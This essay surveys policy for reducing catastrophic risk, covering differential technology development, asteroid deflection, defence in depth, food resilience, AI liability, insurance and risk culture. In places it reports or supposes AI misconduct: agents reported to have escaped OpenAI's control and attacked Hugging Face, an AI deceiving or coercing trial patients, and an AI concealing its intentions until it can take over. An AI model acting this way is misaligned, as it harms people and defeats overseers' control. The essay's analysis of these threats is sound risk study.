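Treaties can fail and leave the dangerous technology in place. A society can prepare for that by making the technology less able to cause irreversible catastrophe. It might develop a vaccine before anyone can make the pathogen, or find ways to grow food after a war has blocked sunlight. A country can do much of this without its rivals' cooperation.

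### Changing the order of arrival

The main strategy is differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. Bostrom named it in *Existential Risks*, but the idea is much older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists of China's Warring States era, who tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbors and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves.

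*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends advancing defensive, safety and substitute technologies. Defensive technologies limit the harm a threat can do, as vaccines do against pathogens. Safety technologies make the dangerous thing itself less dangerous, as a containment system does for a nuclear reactor. Substitutes do the same job at lower risk, as solar panels do in place of coal.

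Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years, the defense against it will arrive in fourteen, and each unprotected year carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The risk over the four-year gap is about 8%. If governments bring the defense forward by two years and delay the danger by one, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk falls to 2%. Delaying both technologies by three years would leave the risk at about 8%.

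Governments can change the order in which technologies arrive by giving grants, especially for protective research whose results no company could sell. They can also promise to buy the resulting product. In 2020 the United States ordered hundreds of millions of doses of Covid-19 vaccines before regulators had approved any, so manufacturers could build production lines without waiting for the trials to finish. Publication rules can give defenders a head start. Computer security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing the details.

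Some protections can't be developed until the danger exists. Vaccine developers may need a sample of the pathogen, and AI researchers may need a capable model to find out how to control it. In such cases, slowing the dangerous technology also delays the protection, so it makes more sense to limit access to the technology while defenders work on it. Sandbrink and colleagues say that developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to change its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible, a modest claim that is believable given the Collingridge dilemma.

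### Which technologies are protective?

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as air filters, vaccines, secure software and tools for checking whether information is true. He called this defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, and offered it as an alternative to people who want all technology to advance as fast as possible.

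Buterin also prefers defense because people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful authority to do it for them. His example is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult and helped small communities govern themselves. Protective technology could therefore reduce the demand for the kind of global surveillance that Bostrom considered in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

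A practical way to apply the test is to ask what would happen if everybody, including attackers, had the technology. Air filters in every building would remove viruses and barely help someone trying to spread one. Software that finds security flaws is harder to classify, because defenders can use it to fix flaws and attackers can use it to exploit them. The result depends on how quickly defenders install fixes, so the same tool may protect a large technology company and endanger a small hospital.

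The intentions behind a technology are a poor guide to whether it will protect people. Gain-of-function researchers want to prevent pandemics, but an accident in their laboratories could start one. A missile defense too weak to stop a full attack makes striking first more tempting, because it might still stop the few missiles the other country had left after being hit. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in 1972 partly for this reason. People seeking money for a project also have an incentive to call it defensive.

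In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested that, besides building defenses, the world might need to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous too quickly. The cut would give defenders time to prepare.

### Finding and moving asteroids

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across, and had done so by about 2011. In *The precipice*, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometers wide hits Earth at 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but only 1 in 120,000 in the next century. The second figure is lower because astronomers had already found about 95% of these asteroids and knew that none of them was on course to hit Earth, so the remaining risk came from those they hadn't found.

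The asteroid survey lowered the estimated risk, though it did not change any asteroid's path. If one had been on a collision course, astronomers could have given decades of warning. They have found fewer than half of the objects at least 140 meters across, which could devastate a region but not the whole world.

On September 26, 2022, NASA tested a way to use such a warning. Its DART spacecraft, weighing less than 600 kilograms, hit a 160-meter asteroid called Dimorphos at about six kilometers per second. Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit. The collision shortened the orbit by 33 minutes, and NASA would have counted 73 seconds as a success. Debris flying backward from the impact made the push about 3.6 times as strong as it would have been from the spacecraft's momentum alone.

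DART changed its target asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimeters per second. An asteroid orbiting the sun shifts by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time, because changing its speed also changes how long each orbit takes. Ten years after a push like DART's, the asteroid would be about 2,600 kilometers from where it would have been. Moving it by the Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometers, would take about 25 years. A one-kilometer asteroid has more than 200 times the mass, so engineers would need many more spacecraft or a nuclear explosion to deflect it.

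In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Nature* that people who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Far more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so a malicious government would have many to choose from. They supported the search for asteroids but opposed building a deflection system before anyone needed it.

Their argument is strong because the natural risk is so small. By Ord's figure, even a perfect deflection system would increase the total danger if the chance of someone using it to cause an impact were more than 1 in 120,000 a century. But an asteroid would be very hard to use as a weapon, because the attacker would have to steer it accurately for years while astronomers watched and other countries tried to push it back. The warning applies more to powerful nuclear systems kept ready for use than to small spacecraft like DART.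 The survey has reduced the estimated risk more than anything else so far, and it carries little of this danger.

### Three chances to stop an extinction

A catastrophe can kill everyone only if people fail to prevent it, fail to contain it and fail to survive it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), write the probability of extinction as

p = c × g × e

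where c is the chance that a catastrophe begins, g is the chance that it becomes global once it has begun, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone.

If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of starting, a 30% chance of becoming global once it starts, and a 10% chance of causing extinction once it is global, the chance of extinction is 0.3%. Halving any of the three probabilities lowers it to 0.15%. The proportional reduction matters more than the number of percentage points. Cutting the first probability from 10% to 5% halves the risk of extinction, while the same five-point cut to the second, from 30% to 25%, only lowers it to 0.25%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore suggest asking how many times a given amount of money could halve each probability.

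The first improvements to each defense are usually the cheapest, so a large enough budget should normally pay for all three. A small budget may be better spent on one. The best choice also depends on the hazard.

| Hazard | Prevent it | Contain it | Survive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Find it and push it away | Almost impossible after impact | Food that needs no sunlight |
| Engineered pandemic | Laboratory security, checks on DNA orders | Early detection, masks, vaccines | Isolated communities |
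| Nuclear war | Arms agreements, reliable warning systems | Few chances after the first launches | Food, distant islands |
| Hostile AI | Testing, limits on development | Shutting down or isolating computers | Hard if the AI looks for survivors |

Halving c reduces the risk of extinction as much as halving e does, but it also makes disasters that leave survivors less likely, and governments care about those too. In the example, halving c lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 3% to 1.5%, while halving e leaves it at 3%. Prevention therefore saves more lives for the same reduction in extinction risk.

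### When one cause defeats every defense

The 0.3% is right only if g and e describe how well the later defenses would work after the earlier ones had failed, but people can easily estimate them from ordinary conditions instead. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single cause, such as a world war, defeats all three defenses. The chance of extinction is then about 1.3%, more than four times the original figure. Halving one of the ordinary probabilities lowers it only to about 1.15%, so it would be better to spend the money on preventing such a war.

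Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the deadliest accident in aviation as a smaller example. A terrorist attack closed one airport, and the diverted planes crowded another so badly that aircraft had to taxi along the runway, where two planes collided. Keeping taxiing planes off the runway was a safety measure, and the attack had removed it before anyone at the second airport made a mistake.

AI could connect defenses in a similar way. If hospitals, power companies and emergency services all depend on the same model, one fault could affect them together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the institutions that should prevent a disaster may also have to organize the recovery. A government that has lost control of its communications cannot stop an attack or distribute food afterwards.

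An intelligent adversary is a worse kind of shared cause because it can plan for every defense. Unlike a virus, an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would search for people on remote islands, and could wait until several defenses were weak at once. Suppose a hostile AI has the same chance of appearing as the original catastrophe (c = 10%), but raises g to 80% and e to 90%. The chance of extinction is then 7.2%, or 24 times the original 0.3%.

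The abilities that let an AI escape its developers would probably also help it get past later defenses. This makes prevention much more important for a hostile AI than for an asteroid or a natural pandemic. Backup systems would still be useful if they used different software and could run without a network, since the AI would then have to defeat each one separately.

### Food, refuges and early detection

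Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* (2022) that soot from a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could cut world calorie production by about 90% within three to four years. More than five billion people could starve. World grain stocks would last about four months at normal consumption. Storing enough grain to feed everyone for five years would take close to nine billion tonnes, about three times the annual harvest.

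People would therefore have to produce food without much sunlight. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce examined options such as growing mushrooms on dead trees, turning plant fiber into sugar and feeding natural gas to edible bacteria. *Seaweed as a resilient food solution after a nuclear war* (2024), by Florian Jehn and colleagues, simulated seaweed farms in tropical oceans and found that within 9 to 14 months they could produce the equivalent of 45% of human food demand. Seaweed contains so much iodine that people could eat only part of the harvest, and the rest would become animal feed or fuel.

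These results make mass starvation look less inevitable, but they depend on people still being able to build farms, run ships and cooperate. Nobody has tested any of this on that scale. Existing food would also have to last until the new supply was ready. Small trials now could show how fast production can grow, and would cost little compared with storing years of grain.

Islands could protect people from both famine and disease. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2023), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island countries on 13 factors and found Australia and New Zealand among the most promising. Both export a lot of food. But New Zealand's only oil refinery closed in 2022, so without trade its farmers would soon run short of diesel. An island refuge needs spare parts and local fuel as well as distance.

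Some researchers have proposed underground shelters with crews always inside. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note the objection that submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some of this protection, so another shelter may add little. It would add more if it had the seeds, tools and skills needed to rebuild, which a submarine crew would mostly lack.

Stockpiles are simpler, but governments have to keep refilling them. In March 2020 the American national stockpile held only about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought the country would need in a severe pandemic. Masks are useful against almost any airborne disease, so a country can store them before it knows which one it will face.

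Monitoring gives people more time to use such supplies. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days earlier is one thirty-second the size. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there had become paralyzed, and health officials offered extra vaccine doses to children aged one to nine. This depended on already having a vaccine and a test for the virus. An engineered pathogen would be harder to detect, because scientists would need to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and notice something unfamiliar.

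### The interval before an AI ability spreads

Once an AI company has built a model with a dangerous ability, other developers can usually reproduce that ability for less money. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $100,000 six years later.

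In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues from this trend that permanent restrictions on a fixed level of AI ability would become steadily more intrusive and less effective. She imagines a world in which bombs need less and less uranium. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors eventually have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. Controls on the most advanced models are more practical because they affect only the few developers who can afford to build such models.

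Toner recommends using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between clear warning of a dangerous ability and the point at which almost anyone can use it. Companies can extend the buffer by keeping a new model private for a while, and researchers can extend it by predicting the ability sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help untrained people make known pathogens, so defenders should already be preparing.

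Bernardi and colleagues divide those preparations into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. Against terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid, a government could detect intruders and prosecute attackers, use AI to find and fix software flaws, and practice restarting the grid while hospitals run on backup power. It would then measure whether each step had worked and repeat the process for the remaining risks. Two American research agencies funded work to harden infrastructure software before AI tools for finding flaws had spread.

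Whether this is enough depends on how fast defenders can move. Suppose hospitals need 24 months to replace vulnerable systems, evaluators give four months' warning of a new hacking ability, and free models have it eight months after it first appears. The hospitals then have a 12-month buffer and are exposed for another 12 months. Keeping the ability out of free models for six more months, or replacing the systems six months sooner, would halve the exposure. But if another dangerous ability arrives every few months, defenders will fall further behind each time.

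Toner admits that she would not like humanity's chances if several threats arrived together within a few years. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people have long experience with misused tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. The preparations have also hardly begun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make societies resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

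### Resilience or restriction?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Toner and argue that resilience should be the main defense against catastrophe. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses need time to turn new methods into products and reorganize around them. They also expect people to remain in control. On this view, societies can adapt to AI's dangers as they appear.

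They think attempts to restrict who has powerful AI would fail, partly because the necessary knowledge is already widespread, and would also make society more fragile. If everyone relies on a few companies' models, one flaw affects everybody, and defenders who have counted on a model staying secret will be unprepared when someone steals it. Measures such as controlling access to dangerous biological materials work whether an attacker got help from AI, a website or a textbook.

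Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting whistleblowers and institutions such as the free press, giving governments more technical expertise, providing early warnings, and helping defenders use AI. They expect these measures to be useful however AI develops, and people who fear superintelligence could accept nearly all of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favor more competition and openly released models, though they admit that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They want policymakers to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. To preserve option value, a government unsure whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right should adopt their other recommendations first and wait before encouraging the open release of the most capable models.

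The main objection to relying on resilience is that it assumes people can survive the failures, as Wildavsky's version did. Bernardi and colleagues, who support adaptation, also warn that some harms could become permanent if nobody stops them in time. Adaptation to AI works best against misuse by people with limited aims and resources, and worst against an AI that could take control permanently. Even then, secure computers and checks on DNA orders would help by leaving a hostile AI fewer ways to act.

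Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the argument in May 2026 in the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They conceded that AI might again give attackers an advantage in hacking, that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. But they pointed out that powerful programs for finding software flaws had been freely available for years and had become mainly defensive tools. They still thought restrictions would gain a few months at most, since open models were only months behind the best closed ones.

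Two months later, OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The May essay had objected to restricting AI companies partly because the burden would fall on people who make tools rather than the criminals who misuse them. That objection applies poorly to the July attack, which involved no criminal customer and in which the company that built the agents was also running them. Requiring OpenAI to contain its own systems is much closer to ordinary safety regulation than to the extraordinary intervention Kapoor and Narayanan oppose.

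The limited damage is some evidence for their view, but *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, warns that nobody can count on later incidents being as mild.

Resilience also requires much unexciting work from governments. Kapoor and Narayanan say Congress would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments would have to improve their defenses. A president can restrict a handful of companies much more easily. They think this helps explain why American spending on resilience has been disappointing, even though many people on both sides of the AI debate support it.

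## Institutions that correct the neglect of prevention

Governments spent little on prevention long before AI. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) reports that from 1985 to 2004, the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on natural disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Politicians have even less reason to prevent an existential catastrophe. Suppose a safety program would cost $1 billion and prevent an expected $5 billion of harm, spread evenly over the world's people. Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people, would receive $200 million of the benefit. Even India and China would each get less than $1 billion, so no government that counted only its own citizens would pay for the program alone. Many of the people who would benefit also haven't been born, so they can't vote.

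Voters also can't see whether prevention has worked. At a yearly risk of 0.2%, a four-year term has a 99.2% chance of passing without a catastrophe. A president who halved the risk would raise that to 99.6%, a difference nobody could detect.

### What voters reward

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared spending on disaster relief and preparedness with votes in more than 3,000 American counties over five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for the national result in each election. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. At that rate, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

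Presidents also sent more relief to counties that already supported them, which could inflate the estimated effect of relief on votes. Healy and Malhotra controlled for each county's previous vote to reduce this problem, but their evidence is still weaker than experimental evidence.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1% over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, a saving of about $7.37 per dollar within four years. Flood defenses last longer than that, so Healy and Malhotra added the later savings, allowing for interest and wear, and got a total of about $15 per dollar. This is an average, and governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less. It could save much less and still be worth spending.

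Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. They did not reward preparedness projects that were unusually large or that began and ended within one president's term. Short memory does not seem to explain this, since spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Individuals received just 0.4% of preparedness money, which is too little to tell whether direct payments would make preparedness popular too.

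Governments sometimes prepare generously. They did so with airport security after the September 11 attacks, and passengers see the results every time they fly. In the late 1990s the American disaster agency, FEMA, tried to make preparedness visible through Project Impact, which gave communities $500,000 or $1 million each to plan with local businesses. Compared with the previous election, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck one of the areas the program had helped to prepare.

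A politician who neglected prevention can still win some credit after an ordinary disaster by helping the victims. After an existential catastrophe, there would be no relief effort and no election in which voters could punish the people responsible.

### Offices for the future

Several countries have created public bodies to make politicians consider the long term. Their powers differ a great deal.

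| Body | What it could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Advise Congress | Created in 1972, closed in 1995 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Advise parliament and question the government | Created in 1993, permanent since 2000 |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Advise, and delay bills | Created in 2001, inactive after 2006 |
| Hungary's commissioner for future generations | Investigate, go to court, seek to suspend decisions | Began in 2008, lost most powers in 2012 |
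| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Review public bodies and make recommendations | Began in 2016, still active |
| Project Impact | Spend money on preparedness | Canceled in 2001 |

None of these institutions could veto a law. Israel's commissioner came closest, because he could ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which might delay it. Members of parliament complained about the cost and interference, and did not replace him when his term ended. In Hungary, a new constitution made the commissioner a deputy to the general human rights ombudsman.

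An institution with little power can still be closed. The US Office of Technology Assessment could only give advice, cost around $20 million a year, and had a board with equal numbers from both parties. In 1984 it published a study which found that a near-perfect defense against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on, and supporters of President Reagan's missile defense program never forgave it. After Republicans won Congress ten years later, they closed the office to show they could cut Congress's own budget.

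The Finnish committee has a different advantage because its members sit in parliament and come from all the main parties, so the people who would have to vote to abolish it would lose something by doing so. The government must also send parliament a report on the long-term future once each term, and the committee responds to it. These ties to parliament seem the most likely reason the committee has survived, though six cases are too few to be sure, and Hungary's commissioner post ended during a much wider overhaul of the state.

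A body's survival also doesn't show that it changed anything. The best-known possible example of a changed decision is a proposed motorway around the Welsh city of Newport. A planning inspector supported it, but the commissioner argued that it was incompatible with the Well-being of Future Generations Act, the 2015 law that created her office. In 2019 Wales's first minister rejected the road because of its cost and the environmental damage. The law may have led him to give the environment more weight, but a government short of money might have made the same choice without it. It's even harder to name a Finnish decision that would have gone the other way without the committee.

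### Laws that require an assessment

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defense bill. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess the risk of global catastrophes over the next 30 years, repeat the assessment at least every ten years, and plan how to protect civilians.

RAND published the first assessment in October 2024. It covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and supervolcanoes, and concluded that the overall risk had been rising. The assessment gives officials a common list to plan from, and the law keeps a new president from forgetting the subject. But the law doesn't require anyone to reduce the risks, and it gives agencies no money to do so. It also allows ten years between assessments, which is far too long for AI.

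In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created an advisory body solely for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It appointed 40 experts to the panel in February 2026, over American objections. The panel summarizes the evidence each year but does not tell governments what to do, and it does not cover military uses. It could help rivals agree on the facts before they negotiate. However, its reports will have little effect on a government whose voters give it no reason to act on them.

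### The judgment-proof problem

Companies also neglect prevention when other people would bear most of the harm. The usual legal remedy is liability, which makes a company pay for the damage it does, but a company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this limit weakens a company's reasons to be careful.

Suppose an AI developer has assets of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer would lose only its assets, so it expects to pay $1 billion. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $50 billion to society but only $500 million to the developer. If the catastrophe were extinction, the developer would pay nothing, because nobody would be alive to sue it.

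In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much care to take. Say that spending x billion dollars on safety lowers the risk from 1% to 1% ÷ (1 + x). Society's total cost, in billions, is then

x + 100 ÷ (1 + x)

which is lowest when x is 9. The company would replace the 100 with 1% of its own assets. The table shows what it would choose to spend if courts made it pay for any harm it caused, ignoring the small effect of safety spending on its assets.

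| Company's assets | Spending on safety | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 1% |
| $400 billion | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| $1.6 trillion | $3 billion | 0.25% |
| $10 trillion | $9 billion | 0.1% |

This form of liability is called strict, because the victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Under the alternative, negligence, a company that takes proper care pays nothing. Shavell found that this exemption gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. In this example, the company would spend the full $9 billion once its assets passed $2.5 trillion under negligence, compared with $10 trillion under strict liability.

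To find negligence, a court has to know what proper care is, and nobody knows that for frontier AI. Victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and American courts do not accept a decision not to build the system as such a precaution. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, therefore favors strict liability for some harms from AI. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

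The problem is much smaller for lesser disasters. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so any of them could pay a $20 billion judgment. Ordinary liability can give such companies good reasons to prevent a disaster of that size, though smaller startups could go bankrupt before paying. Much larger catastrophes require some way of charging companies in advance.

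### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that when a limited harm reveals a risk of a far larger one, courts should charge for the larger risk by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation to the victim.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't recruit enough patients honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The system has turned out to have dangerous tendencies, and its developer was lucky that they appeared in a drug trial. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil sets each victim's punitive damages at

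S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm that nobody could ever collect damages for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or released the system. C_P is the victim's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm the company could expect to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the victim's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If the precautions that would halve the chance of this injury would also halve the chance of catastrophe, E_P is 1. If they would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this value across all the compensable harms.

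Suppose the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so 8 billion deaths would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and N is $80 billion. If C_T is $100 million and the last fraction is 1, a patient with $1 million in ordinary damages would get another $800 million.

American law is far from allowing this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on a catastrophe that did not happen. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times compensation would rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are 800 times the compensation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also doubts that such awards would make clear to companies what to fix. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. It would also let companies know the rule before the first case, which matters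 if AI advances faster than lawsuits.

The company's assets still limit what it can pay. Suppose the developer with $100 billion in the earlier example has a 20% chance of a near miss. A court would have to award $500 billion after the near miss to charge it for the full $100 billion of expected harm. The developer has only $100 billion, so it expects to pay at most $20 billion. That is far below the harm it risks, but about 20 times what it would expect to pay if courts could act only after the catastrophe.

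The proposal depends on near misses happening. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was roughly the sort of case Weil has in mind, with limited damage, an identifiable developer and a victim able to sue. But a capable AI that hid its intentions until it could take control might produce no such warning. Weil concedes that his framework would not work well if companies expected warnings to be rare. He also admits that companies could be tempted to prevent embarrassing small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely, which is why his formula gives so much weight to the connection between small incidents and catastrophe.

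Jurors would also have to estimate N. Weil replies, in a commentary for LawAI, that every policy for reducing AI risk rests at least implicitly on an estimate of the danger. That is true, but some policies need a much rougher estimate than others. A legislator can support a safety test after deciding that the risk exceeds some low threshold. A jury that can't tell a one-in-a-million risk from one in ten thousand would not know whether to award $80 billion or $8 trillion.

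### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a model. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse to cover the most dangerous ones. Companies with few assets rarely buy enough insurance voluntarily. In one of Shavell's examples, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm would spend 70% of the premium covering losses they would not have to pay if uninsured.

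Compulsory insurance can make a company more careless if the insurer can't see what the company is doing. Shavell describes an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Without insurance, the utility would train its operators well to avoid losing everything, but once insured it might save money on training if the insurer wouldn't notice. AI developers could likewise neglect precautions that outsiders find hard to judge, so insurers would need much the same access as embedded evaluators.

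Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve almost nothing. If companies had to carry only about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could, and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He would require only the few frontier developers to each buy at least around $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. He would not let them use their own subsidiaries, or let insurers exclude harms such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure.

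Insurers are unlikely to offer this voluntarily. They told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars at a yearly price of about 6 to 10% of the maximum payout, whereas ordinary cyber insurance usually costs 0.05 to 0.5%. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He would encourage AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide cover if the companies didn't. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have reason to watch each other and share safety research.

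Even this would cover only a tiny part of an existential risk. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion for a single company, which is 0.2% of the harm in the earlier example. An insurer whose maximum payout is $2 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $2 billion or $10 trillion. Trout replies that the risks of smaller and larger disasters are related, so preventing the smaller ones should help prevent the larger ones. This is plausible when the cause is weak security or careless testing, but less convincing for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, a case in which damages for near misses also fail.

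### What nuclear insurers do

Nuclear power is the closest precedent, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends copying the main features of its liability rules for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry insurance, and victims of a serious accident can claim without proving carelessness. In effect, claims go to the operator's insurance rather than to its suppliers. If the damage exceeds that insurance, every reactor operator contributes to a second fund. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion, and the industry is not liable for damage beyond that amount.

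American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer of insurance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts its prices according to what the inspections find. This is good evidence that insurers can supervise a dangerous industry. But they work alongside a strict government regulator, so it's hard to say how much they contribute to safety. Reactors are also much easier to inspect than AI, because their physics is well understood and their design doesn't change every few months.

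The liability cap leaves the public to bear the largest losses, which critics call a subsidy. But removing the cap would not ensure that operators could pay for those losses. Japan's nuclear operators had unlimited liability and had to hold 120 billion yen of cover for each plant. The Fukushima accident has cost more than 20 trillion yen, and the government had to rescue the plant's owner so that victims would continue to be paid.

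Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar pool for AI, in which all the companies would share the damages that one of them could not pay. Riskier companies would pay more. Possible measures of risk include computing power and revenue. Sharing the damages would give companies a reason to object to a reckless rival. But five companies with $100 billion each could pay only 5% of a $10 trillion loss.

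### A tax on risk

A tax could charge developers for the whole risk before any accident happens, without requiring an insurer rich enough to cover it. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the danger they create. Like a private insurer, the government could not pay out after human extinction, so premiums for that risk would work as a tax, which the government could spend on safety research.

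In the earlier example, the developer would owe $100 billion for a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. If it spent $9 billion on safety and cut the risk to 0.1%, its tax would fall to $10 billion, so it would choose the level of safety that is best for society. A developer that couldn't afford the tax would have to make its system safer or not build it.

The government would have to estimate the risk for each system, and confusing a 0.1% risk with a 1% risk would change the bill by $90 billion. Developers would dispute every estimate. Instead, the government could tax something it can measure, such as the computing power used in training. But careful and reckless developers would then pay the same tax on models of the same size, so the tax would encourage smaller models but not safer ones. Discounts for precautions that inspectors can confirm would help, provided those precautions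 reduce the risk.

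## How culture shapes a society's response to new technology

Countries with the same evidence often treat the same technology differently. Germany closed its nuclear reactors, while France kept getting most of its electricity from nuclear power. This may be because people's values affect which dangers they notice and whom they trust to judge them. If so, the same warning about AI could lead to strict rules in one country and be ignored in another.

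### Which dangers people choose to fear

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, so people have to choose which ones to worry about. For example, the Lele of central Africa, whom Douglas had studied, suffered from many serious tropical diseases but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they blamed on particular kinds of wrongdoing. Douglas and Wildavsky thought people pay most attention to dangers when worrying about them supports their way of life, often by giving them someone to blame, though they didn't claim that such dangers were imaginary.

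Douglas and Wildavsky linked the dangers Americans worry about to their values. People who value free markets tend to worry about threats to trade and prosperity. People who value order and rank tend to trust experts and worry about war or crime. Members of egalitarian groups, who distrust big companies and governments, tend to worry about pollution and dangerous technology. Douglas and Wildavsky explained the growth of the environmental movement partly by the growth of these egalitarian groups.

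Critics replied that a theory this flexible can explain almost any fear afterwards. It also doesn't establish whether the fear is justified. Egalitarians who distrusted the companies selling lead and asbestos turned out to be right about the danger. Later researchers used questionnaires to measure people's values and compared them with their fears. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that values explained only a small part of the differences in people's fears.

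### An experiment with nanotechnology

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, made the theory testable. He uses the term cultural cognition for people's tendency to fit their beliefs about a risk to their values. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) chose to study nanotechnology, the making of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. Few people had opinions about it, and over 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

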